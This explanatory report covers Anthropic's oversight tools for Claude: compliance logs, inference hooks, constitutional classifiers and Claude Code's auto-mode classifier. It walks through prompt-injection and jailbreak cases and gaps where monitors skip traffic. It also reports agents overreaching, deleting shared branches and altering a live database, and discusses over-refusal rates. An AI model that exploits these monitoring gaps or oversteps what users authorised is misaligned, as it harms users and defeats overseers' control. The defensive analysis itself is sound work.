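Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes an Activity Feed of events and separate calls that fetch content. For each event, such as a login, a new chat, a file upload or a changed setting, the feed records who did it and when. An entry can include the user's email address, network address and browser, but according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, it never includes the text of a prompt or an answer. Events are available within a minute, and Anthropic keeps them for six years. Recording starts when a company enables the API, so a company that enables it after an incident gets almost no earlier events.

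The content calls return chats, uploaded files, and transcripts of sessions in Cowork and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, new messages from sessions on employees' machines typically appear within minutes. The parcel transcript would contain the employee's request, the old ticket, the email Claude asked to send, the delivery company's reply and the final answer.

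Transcripts leave out Claude's hidden reasoning, the system prompt, tool definitions and images. By default, each tool input and each text entry in a tool result is also cut to 10,000 bytes, or roughly 2,500 tokens of English. An injection near the end of a long ticket history would be missing unless the security tool requested the higher limit of about 1 MiB. Anthropic doesn't mask passwords or personal data in the transcripts, so every copy needs protection.

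The security tool has to request this data from Anthropic. If each request covers only sessions active since the previous request, the tool can permanently miss a session that Anthropic was still indexing at the time of the previous request. Anthropic therefore advises overlapping the time ranges by a few minutes and discarding duplicates.

### What a security tool can do afterwards

Anthropic's *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (2026) announced 28 integrations in May, and the list has since passed 100. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* describes what they do. eSentire compares Claude activity with records from laptops, login systems and cloud services, and its staff investigate and respond. CrowdStrike offers automated responses, and CloudEagle.ai can remove a user's access. These product descriptions give no figures for how many incidents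 any of the tools detect.

The API's permissions cover reading and deletion. A tool can delete a chat that contains card numbers, but not a Cowork or Claude Code session. According to Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*, deletion is immediate and permanent, and a tool should archive the content first. Otherwise, deletion could destroy evidence or, if the alarm was false, an employee's work. To suspend an account, the tool has to act through another system, such as the one that manages staff logins.

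Suspension a few minutes after the first alert could stop someone who is copying customer records in small batches over an afternoon, but it can't recall an email that Claude has already sent.

### How a hook handles the parcel complaint

Anthropic released inference hooks as a beta on 5 August 2026. *Inference hooks* (Anthropic, 2026) presents them mainly as data loss prevention, which means stopping staff from sending confidential material to places it shouldn't go. At launch, the protocol had one kind of check, which ran before each model request. The current documentation adds a second, which runs before tool calls, and no longer labels the feature a beta. In the parcel case, the order of events described in *Inference hooks* would be as follows.

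1. The employee asks Claude to deal with the complaint, and the request reaches Anthropic's servers.
2. Anthropic sends the conversation to the company's server, with a signature that proves where it came from.
3. The server answers "allow" or "deny" while Claude waits. If it denies the request, the model never receives it, and the employee gets an explanation.
4. Claude asks to fetch the old ticket. Anthropic sends this tool call to the server and waits for another verdict before the tool runs.
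5. The ticket arrives. Claude needs a new model request to read it, so Anthropic first sends the server the conversation again, now including the ticket.
6. Claude asks to email the delivery company, and the same two checks cover the email and any reply that the tool returns.
7. Claude writes its answer, which goes to the employee unchecked.

At step 5, the server can catch an indirect injection before the model reads it. *Claude Enterprise Inference Hooks* (Levi, 2026), a security vendor's review, points out that the server must scan the tool results, not just the employee's latest message, to do this.

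### What the server receives

The server receives the conversation as the employee sees it, including tool calls, tool results and text extracted from attachments. It usually also gets the employee's email address and the name of the application. Anthropic withholds system prompts, tool definitions, hidden reasoning, and the raw contents of files and images, so a screenshot of a customer database passes without inspection.

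The tool-call check contains less context than the prompt check. According to Anthropic's *Develop an Inference hooks integration*, it includes only Claude's latest message, because an earlier check already sent the rest. To judge whether an email fits the complaint, the server has to store the earlier conversation and match it to the tool call by session identifier, which isn't always present. The server also gives a single verdict for all the tool calls in a message, so if Claude asks to look up an order and email a stranger at the same time, the server has to allow both or block both.

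The server can only allow or deny a whole request. It can't mask a card number and let the rest through, as a LiteLLM check can. On claude.ai, a denied message stays in the conversation, and the app sends it again with every later message. A server that checks the whole conversation will therefore keep denying requests until the employee edits the denied message or starts a new chat.

According to the documentation, hooks run on Anthropic's servers after the message has left the employee's device. Blocking a message keeps it from the model, but the Claude product still stores it under the usual retention rules. This contradicts The Next Web's *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data*, which reported that blocked data stays inside the company.

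The unchecked answer in step 7 is a documented limit. Bedrock can check an answer as it streams, but a hook checks it only if the employee continues the conversation, because the answer is then included in the next transcript. This gap matters more for text that the model produces itself, such as a wrong refund deadline or dangerous advice, than for confidential records, which the server can block in a tool result before Claude reads and repeats them.

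A few other requests skip the hook, including automatic code reviews that Anthropic hosts, some calls to claude.ai's built-in tools, and a small share of tool calls in voice mode. The hook also doesn't cover Claude models that a company uses through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud.

Most of the delay comes from the company's own server. A task with 20 sequential tool calls needs 41 checks: one for the first prompt, one before each tool call runs and one before Claude reads each result. At 0.1 seconds each, the checks add about four seconds.

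Hooks differ from similar products because the customer chooses the detector that makes the decision. Google and Microsoft also offer inline checks for their workplace assistants, but Levi notes that the customer only configures those filters and the vendor runs them. A hook can use any detector that answers in time, so its miss rate and false-positive rate are those of the detector.

### Shadow mode and partial rollout

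Like Cloudflare's log mode, shadow mode collects verdicts on real traffic but blocks nothing. It can still delay tool calls, which wait for a verdict. The company also can't use it to test how it would cope with an outage, because requests go through even if the server fails.

Administrators can also inspect only a percentage of requests. Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks* explains that Anthropic decides at random, separately for each turn of a conversation, whether to inspect it. At 10%, a malicious ticket that Claude fetches in the first turn has a 10% chance of being inspected before Claude reads it. Later checks include the earlier conversation, so the chance that the server receives the ticket at least once rises to 41% over five turns, but Claude may have sent the email by then.

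Requests outside the chosen percentage and requests from staff in excluded roles go through even if the company has told Anthropic to block whatever the server can't check. If administrators choose to inspect only selected roles, the hook skips the organization's owners, whose accounts have the most power. Both options suit a trial, but they leave some requests unchecked until someone turns them off.

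### Failing open or failing closed

The company chooses what happens when its server doesn't return a valid verdict in time. The default time limit is five seconds, and administrators can set it anywhere from one millisecond to ten seconds. By default, the hook fails open ("Allow the request"), and the model receives the prompt unchecked. Administrators can make it fail closed by selecting "Block the request" instead.

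Inline checks can fail even without an outage. Anthropic sends conversations untruncated, and in practice they can reach about 10 MB, but nginx, a common web server, rejects requests above 1 MB by default. Anthropic treats that rejection as a failure, so a company that fails open would leave its longest conversations unchecked until someone raised the limit. Anthropic also treats a denial sent as an error code as a failure, because only a properly formatted "deny" counts, so a company that fails open would let the denied conversation through.

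MintMCP, a vendor that offers a server for these hooks, recommends failing closed with a ten-second limit. Anthropic advises setting the limit as low as the server can reliably meet. A ten-second limit gives a slow detector time to finish, but if the server hangs, every employee waits that long for each request to fail.

Repeated failures trip a circuit breaker. Anthropic then stops contacting the server and applies the company's failure setting to every request the server would have inspected. Employees no longer wait for a timeout, but their requests are either all allowed through unchecked or all blocked, depending on the setting.

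Ten minutes after the breaker trips, Anthropic starts sending test requests, at most about one a minute, and resumes normal checks when the server gives a valid answer. A two-minute fault can therefore cause a ten-minute outage unless an administrator resets the breaker by hand. If an administrator changes any hook setting in the meantime, the test requests stop. So if a company that fails closed switches to "Allow the request" to get staff working again, checks don't resume until somebody turns enforcement back on.

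The breaker doesn't count failed connections, so a server that is completely offline may never trip it or trigger the alert to administrators. The company needs its own monitoring to detect such outages.

A rough calculation shows when failing closed is worth the disruption. Let *p* be the share of requests that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks that the server would have caught, *L* the average loss from one of those attacks, and *c* the cost of blocking a request. Failing closed is cheaper when:

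p·d·L > c

The number of requests during the outage cancels out because it multiplies both sides. Suppose one request in ten thousand is an attack, the server catches 99% of attacks, and each blocked request costs $2 of an employee's time. Failing closed saves money if an average attack would cost more than about $20,000. A weaker detector makes failing closed harder to justify. If the server caught only 37% of attacks, as Prompt Guard 2 did with indirect injections in Fomin's test, the break-even loss would be about $54,000.

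Two things can change the result. The server needs a public address, so an attacker may be able to overload it and attack while it is down, which raises *p* for those outages. But employees who lose access to Claude may switch to a personal account or another company's chatbot, where the hook checks nothing. Failing closed could then expose the same customer records it was meant to protect.

| | Fail open | Fail closed |
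|---|---|---|
| Employees during an outage | Keep working, perhaps after a wait | Can't use Claude |
| Attacks during an outage | Reach the model unchecked | Don't reach the model |
| Extra risk | An attacker causes the outage | Staff move to unmonitored tools |
| Work afterwards | Check what went through | Catch up on delayed tasks |

The setting applies to the whole organization, so a company cannot vary it by use. It can exempt some staff only by excluding their roles, which leaves their use uninspected even when the server is working.

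Once its server recovers from a fail-open outage, a company can partly make up for the missed checks by exporting the conversations from that period through the Compliance API and running the same detector over them. The Activity Feed records each unchecked request until the breaker trips, then only the trip itself. It never records the automatic recovery, so the company has to get the end time from its own server's log.

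### The case for checking afterwards

An out-of-band detector doesn't hold up work, so it can take as long as it needs. The slowest LLM judge in GovTech's test took about four seconds, which would be barely usable inline with a five-second limit and intolerable across 41 checks. On exported transcripts, a company could run that judge on every message and have a second judge review the alarms. If the system fails overnight, it can process the backlog in the morning, provided Anthropic still holds the records. The outage would delay warnings but wouldn't interrupt employees' work.

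A hook also receives the conversation up to that point, so the argument from context is weaker than it looks. The export adds everything that happened next. For example, if an old ticket contained a request to send copies of complaints to an outside address, the later messages may show the employee asking why a stranger received one. The export can also include images that staff upload to chats, although not those in session transcripts. The company can combine the export with other records, and a strange request is more suspicious if they show that it came from a network address the employee has never used.

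Another advantage of export is that it can reveal patterns across sessions. One email to an unfamiliar address looks routine, but five employees' agents writing to the same new address within an hour would have few innocent explanations. A hook server could keep a similar count, since it receives traffic from all of them. But the pattern appears only after the first few emails have been sent, so neither design can use it to stop them.

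False alarms are also less disruptive out-of-band, because they interrupt an analyst instead of the employee. But the detector in the earlier example raised 10,098 alarms per million requests, 99 of them real, and reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 840 hours. The company needs the slower, better detectors to keep the list short enough for its staff to review.

### Which attacks leave a trace

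Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains why the company's engineers prefer to inspect tool results live. Once a malicious result has led an agent to leak data, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call." The paper concludes that there is no signal left to find afterwards because, for example, Claude had permission to send email and did so.

This is true of a log that records only actions. The Activity Feed contains no message text, and a network log may show only a connection to an approved address. An outside researcher reported a case in which hidden instructions in a file made Cowork upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork has to reach Anthropic's service to work. Anthropic has since restricted uploads to the user's own session.

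A session transcript can contain much more because it includes tool results as well as tool calls. If an old ticket contained instructions to email customer records to a stranger, and Claude followed them, an investigator could find both the ticket and the email. The observation is therefore too strong for this kind of export. Anthropic's preference for live inspection still makes sense, since the stranger already has the records by the time an investigator reads the transcript. How much evidence the transcript contains depends on how the attack arrived.

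| Event | Activity Feed | Exported content |
|---|---|---|
| Employee pastes card numbers into a chat | A new chat, without its text | The numbers, unless the employee deletes the chat first |
| Old ticket contains an injection | No ticket text | The ticket and the email, up to the size limit |
| Web search result contains an injection | No search text | In a session on the employee's machine, the query but not the results |
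| Image in a session contains an injection | No image | At most a placeholder |
| Local tool secretly copies data elsewhere | Nothing about the copy | Only Claude's request and what the tool reported back |
| Employee uses a personal account | Nothing | Nothing |

A surviving trace may still show nothing suspicious. In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that read like ordinary instructions. Claude sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 runs. A transcript would contain the whole exchange, but it would look like Claude carrying out an employee's request. Anthropic concludes that a classifier had nothing unusual to catch, and that only limits on which files and servers the agent can reach would have prevented the theft.

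A detector that examines actions has more evidence than one that examines wording. Reading a credentials file and then contacting an unknown server is suspicious whoever asked for it. A hook could deny such a tool call before it ran, if the company had written a rule for it. A tool using the Compliance API could find the call minutes later and alert staff to replace the stolen keys.

A company can also use findings from the export to update its hook server. If an investigator finds that an employee's agent has emailed customer records to a stranger, the company can add that address to the server's block list. The first email has already been sent, but the server can deny later attempts by any agent to email that address.

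## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers: filtering one narrow class of content

A company that uses inference hooks chooses its own detector and rules, but Anthropic also runs classifiers on Claude that enforce Anthropic's rules. The best documented of these screen for detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built the first version and paid people to try to break it.

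Anthropic was mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting that get detailed answers to almost every question in a subject. A person without scientific training who wanted to make a weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't check the answers, so getting a single answer by luck would be of little use.

### Training a classifier from a written list

The rules start as a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. The published example blocks conversations about acquiring, producing or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. It allows school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking. It also allows requests for phishing scams and fake IDs, which are harmful but which this classifier has to learn to ignore.

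A language model that Anthropic hasn't trained to refuse then writes questions and answers for the items on both lists. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. The model also generates new attacks, and contractors supply ordinary harmless questions. If a new danger appears, staff can edit the list and generate new training data without collecting examples by hand.

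Harmful and harmless examples are rewritten in similar ways, which should make it harder for the classifier to treat an odd format as proof of harm. Fomin's datasets allowed that shortcut.

Anthropic used this data to fine-tune two language models. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as Claude writes it and, after every token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the answer stops there. Its training minimises this quantity:

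loss = λ · (next-token loss) + Σ cross-entropy(y, p_t)

Here *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and *p_t* is the classifier's estimate of *y* after *t* tokens. The sum covers every position in the answer, so each token at which the classifier is still wrong adds to the loss. The next-token loss, weighted by λ, keeps the model from moving too far from ordinary language modelling. During training, the highest estimate so far in the answer gradually replaces *p_t*, because in use a single high score ends the answer and later low scores can't restart it.

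Harmful text can still reach the user before an output classifier stops the answer, as with Bedrock's streaming filters. To test this, Sharma and colleagues cut about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts at the token where the classifier would have stopped each one. In 117 cases (1.17%), the text before the cut was harmful.

### The bounty programme and a usable version

Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered all four kinds of weapon. It invited 405 people to a bounty programme, and 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Participants knew the system's architecture and tried to get it to answer ten questions, with up to $15,000 offered for a universal jailbreak. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. For most of the programme, participants could also learn which of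 their answers had passed and try once more.

None of the 113 reports included answers to all ten questions, though nine included answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had more than five acceptable answers. One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak because a fault in the surrounding software kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

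The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so the bounty result is weak evidence of how well a usable filter would perform.

Anthropic then trained smaller classifiers that covered only chemical weapons and tested them on generated jailbreak prompts. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The share of ordinary conversations refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which could be chance. The increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

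The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. Most of the increase came from processing prompts, because the average request contained about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens.

The 0.38% figure depends on filtering a narrow subject. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a model guarded by its constitutional classifiers to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got it to answer all eight, none of them before the sixth day.

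| | Bounty programme | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them.

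Willison was disappointed that the bounty programme aimed only at universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that works on some of the questions also exposes a gap. Sharma and colleagues defend their stricter target partly with a calculation. It assumes a 50-step process in which a person succeeds at each step 95% of the time with full answers and 50% of the time with half-detailed ones. Their best participant got full answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume that an attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise.

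chance per step = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The chance of completing all 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 1 in 13, without the classifiers, and 0.77⁵⁰, or about 1 in 470,000, with them. Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative. It assumes that the steps are independent and that a person who fails at one can't ask again, so it could greatly overstate the protection. It also doesn't apply when a single answer is enough to cause the harm, and Willison's objection holds in those cases.

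### Judging the question and the answer together

The original design judged prompts and answers separately, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identified as a weakness because the meaning of an answer can depend on the question. "Yes, pour both into the same bucket" is harmless on its own but dangerous if the question was about two cleaning products that give off a toxic gas when mixed. An output classifier that never receives the question can't tell the difference. The purpose of a prompt may also become clear only once the model starts to answer it.

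Anthropic's replacement, an exchange classifier, reads the prompt first and then each new part of the answer together with everything before it. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier worked well on the whole exchange. But it used about 50% more computation than the original pair of classifiers, since a larger model had to read the answers too.

Anthropic tested this design and two that use less compute in further bounty programmes. The table shows the number of "high-risk" jailbreaks, which got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

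| Design | Relative computation | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

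The results favour the newer designs, but the ratio between the rates is very uncertain because these counts are small. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and if the attempts were independent, there would be a 12% chance of finding one or none. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

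No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final design in about 1,700 hours. The UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and the research group FAR.AI also attacked various versions. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with two exchange classifiers, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### How a probe cuts the cost

The third design in the table saves computation by sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. A small classifier screens everything and passes on about 10%. A high rate of false alarms is acceptable at this stage because a flag only triggers a second check, which the user doesn't notice. However, screening all the traffic still accounted for about 77% of the system's computation.

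The final design replaces the small classifier with a probe, which reads activations that Claude has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues give an example using Google's open Gemma models, in which a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

Training a probe to score unfinished answers is awkward, because each label describes a complete exchange. A harmful answer and a harmless one may open with the same innocent paragraph, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token a different weight in the training loss:

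weight of token t = e^(z_t) / Σ e^(z)

Here *z_t* is the probe's raw score, averaged over the last 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm. The sum covers all scored positions in the exchange. If an exchange had only two positions, with scores of −4 and 3, the second would get 99.9% of the weight. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for scoring the innocent paragraph as harmless, even if the answer later turns harmful. A confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a large penalty, which suits streaming because one flag ends the answer.

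When the probe's score is high enough, the larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the final score gives the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, this kind of pairing did better than a pair of ordinary classifiers, apparently because a probe and a classifier make different mistakes.

Anthropic ran the final design on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges. Those refusals include any real attacks, so the share of harmless exchanges refused is at most about 0.05%. Few of the detectors in earlier sections have a false-positive rate close to that, but they were built to detect a much broader range of content.

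Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures come from different tests. In the paper's table, the refusal rate under the older two-classifier design is 0.073%, so the drop from there is about a third, and both intermediate designs refused even less. Computation fell much more. The final design uses about a twenty-ninth as much as the original, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

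### What happens after a flag

A flagged request isn't always refused. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) described adding instructions to steer Claude's response and, in a narrow set of cases, stopping the response. With Anthropic's newest models, a flagged request often goes to a less capable model.

Anthropic judged Claude Fable 5 capable of seriously helping someone develop a biological weapon. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to Claude Opus 5 instead. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut these handovers by about 85% in its own tests. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly reach Fable 5, but professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design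 is still blocked.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model has the same expanded biological safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 takes over flagged biology requests and Opus 4.8 takes over flagged cybersecurity requests. The user gets a notice of the switch and a label showing which model answered. The replacement model has its own safeguards, so it may also refuse. Anthropic refuses outright any attempt to extract Opus 5.5's hidden reasoning.

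With a handover, a biology student who triggers a false alarm gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none, so Anthropic can accept more false alarms than if each one ended the conversation. Handovers are on by default in Anthropic's own apps but not in its developer API. A company that built the support assistant on the API would have to set up a fallback itself. Otherwise, the assistant would receive a response marked as stopped, and the company would need to decide what to tell the customer.

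Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, including those its biology classifiers flag. This makes it more expensive for attackers to try thousands of variations of a prompt, but honest users also pay when their requests are blocked by mistake.

The blocking rules continue to change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the two as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while direct access to the less restricted Mythos requires vetting. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that by November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are just as robust.

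Anthropic also looks for attacks that the live classifiers missed. In one system, Claude assesses each conversation immediately after responding, and the result goes to offline review. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Fable 5 this system catches 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, with a 1% false-positive rate. The 78% doesn't count harmful conversations that both missed.

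The classifiers can't filter traffic that bypasses them. Constantin reports that Anthropic left them off for 133 million exchanges with its own contractors (*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026).

### Why the method doesn't carry over to prompt injection

The chemical weapons rules define harm by subject, so instructions for producing a nerve agent break them whether they appear in a user's message, a web page or Claude's own output. Anthropic can therefore apply the same rules to everything Opus 5.5 reads, including files and search results, and text the user never typed can trigger a handover.

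The same instruction, however, can be company procedure or an attack, as with the support desk document about forwarding complaints, so no list of allowed and forbidden content can separate the two. Telling them apart requires knowing who wrote the instruction and whether that person may give the assistant orders.

An exchange classifier has more context than one that reads a single message, but it can't identify the author of a ticket that the application pasted in without a label. A probe may not do any better, because Ye and colleagues found that writing style easily distorted a model's internal representation of roles.

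Prompt injection is also harder to detect from the model's output. Someone seeking weapons instructions needs them to appear in the answer, where a filter can still catch them if it missed the request. A successful injection at the support desk may produce only an ordinary email to the wrong recipient.

A company also can't block more the way Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5. Most people could still use that model without asking about biology, but the support assistant would lose the help pages it needs to answer customers if its filter removed nearly every instruction from the documents it retrieved.

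An attacker who plants injections may need only one to work, whereas each partial failure in the 50-step example makes the whole process less likely to succeed. If a filter let through 4.4% of injections, the jailbreak success rate in Anthropic's 2025 test, and each attempt were independent, an attacker making 20 attempts would have a 59% chance of getting at least one through.

Identity matters for weapons research because a vaccine developer and an attacker may ask the same question. Anthropic therefore vets organisations and gives approved ones less restricted access. It can do this once per account, before any conversation starts. Vetting doesn't stop a prompt injection, because a stranger's ticket containing one can reach Claude through an honest employee's account.

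## Claude Code auto mode: checking an agent's actions

Even when an injection leads only to an ordinary-looking email, a filter can check whether the user asked for it. Auto mode makes this kind of check in Claude Code, which works inside a programmer's project and can edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and use the network.

Claude Code originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and that many stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. A quarter of interactive sessions started in "bypass" mode, which skips the prompts altogether, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

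Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with automated checks. Anthropic introduced it in *Auto mode for Claude Code* as a research preview for Team customers. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Anthropic built the classifier partly because its own staff's agents had sometimes gone too far, and it keeps a log of these cases. In one, Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server. In another, it tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for such overreach and for honest mistakes, but the same check applies when a prompt injection has hijacked the agent.

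### Two checks on one task

Suppose an engineer asks Claude Code to fix a bug in the support assistant, and Claude opens an old ticket to reproduce the problem. The ticket contains a hidden instruction to send customer records to an outside address.

1. Claude asks to read the ticket, and Claude Code allows it without consulting the classifier.
2. A detector on Anthropic's servers scans the ticket before Claude receives it. If the text looks like an injection, the detector adds a warning telling Claude to distrust it and keep to the engineer's request.
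3. If Claude still asks to run a command that would send the records, the classifier reads the command and decides whether it can run.
4. If the classifier blocks the command, Claude receives the reason and looks for another way to finish the task.

Anthropic calls the detector in step 2 a probe but doesn't specify whether it reads the model's activations, as the probes in the constitutional classifiers do. The detector never removes the ticket, so a false alarm does little harm because Claude can still use the text. When the alarm is correct, it helps only if Claude heeds the warning.

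The classifier in step 3 is an LLM judge. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic wrote its design account, and now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*.

### Which actions reach the classifier

Checking every action would slow the agent down, so Anthropic divides actions into three tiers.

| Tier | Examples | What happens |
|---|---|---|
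| 1 | Reading and searching files, or anything the user's own rules allow | Runs without the classifier |
| 2 | Editing files inside the project folder | Runs without the classifier |
| 3 | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, changes to files elsewhere | The classifier decides |

Tier 2 relies on version control, which records each change to a project's code and lets a programmer review and undo it. The current documentation adds some exceptions. Edits to certain protected files go to the classifier even inside the project, and Claude Code asks the user the first time Claude uses its file tools to read something outside the project.

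A user's own rules could let an agent's actions bypass auto mode's checks. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts Python or a similar program, which can then do almost anything. Auto mode suspends such broad rules until the user leaves it. Narrow rules, such as permission to run the project's tests, stay in force.

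### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations because the reasoning that led an agent to a bad decision might also persuade the classifier. LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck, by contrast, examines the agent's reasoning.

Anthropic also removes tool results, where indirect injections arrive, from the classifier's input, so the malicious ticket can't influence the classifier directly. The classifier can still judge the command without the ticket, because the engineer asked for a bug fix, which doesn't involve sending customer records to an unknown address.

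When Anthropic also gave the classifier Claude's messages and the tool results, the classifier got worse at judging overreaching actions, perhaps because the longer transcript was harder to read. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. If an engineer writes "cancel my job" and Claude tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up that ID or guessed it. It also can't look up who owns the job.

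Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing context, using sources that are harder for an attacker to control. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks the state of the project and gives the classifier the result. The classifier also receives information on whether an upload's destination is public or private, since an upload that is routine to a private destination can be a leak if the destination is public. It receives CLAUDE.md as well, a file of standing instructions for the project.

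### How it decides what the user authorised

The classifier's prompt contains fixed instructions and three lists that customers can edit: what to trust, what to block, and what to allow as an exception. The first version had more than 20 blocking rules, and the current documentation lists many more. The rules cover actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, sending secrets outside the company, switching off logs, and releasing code that no person has approved.

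The instructions tell the classifier to judge an action by its effect. If Claude writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to assess what the script does, even if the command that starts it looks harmless.

Auto mode also has to decide whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as authorisation. According to Anthropic, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. A force-push overwrites a branch's shared history, so "you can force-push" isn't sufficient approval unless the user also names the branch.

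Users can forbid actions in the same way. If the engineer writes "don't push", the classifier blocks uploads that it would normally allow. But it finds this instruction by rereading the conversation before each action, and the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a written "deny" rule for anything that must never run, since software enforces those rules without interpreting the conversation.

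### Two stages and what each gets wrong

Like the more efficient constitutional classifiers, this one has a quick first stage and a slower second one. The first stage outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage reads the same text and reasons step by step before deciding. Because their inputs are nearly identical, the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

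Anthropic measured the results on three sets of actions.

| Actions tested | Number | Error | Stage one alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Of 10,000 harmless calls, stage one flags about 850. Stage two clears all but about 40, which stay blocked. If errors are independent, the second stage cuts the chance of at least one false block in a task that needs 20 checked commands from 83% to about 8%.

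Stage two also releases some dangerous actions that stage one had flagged. Out of every 100 overreaching actions, stage one flags about 93, and stage two releases about 10 of those, or one in nine. It releases 39 of 982 synthetic leaks, about one in 25. Most of the added risk therefore comes from overreach, where the user's wishes are less clear.

The 17% miss rate corresponds to only 9 misses out of 52 cases, which is consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 30% at 95% confidence. The 6.6% can't be a single count of these 52 cases, since 3 misses would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, because it came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

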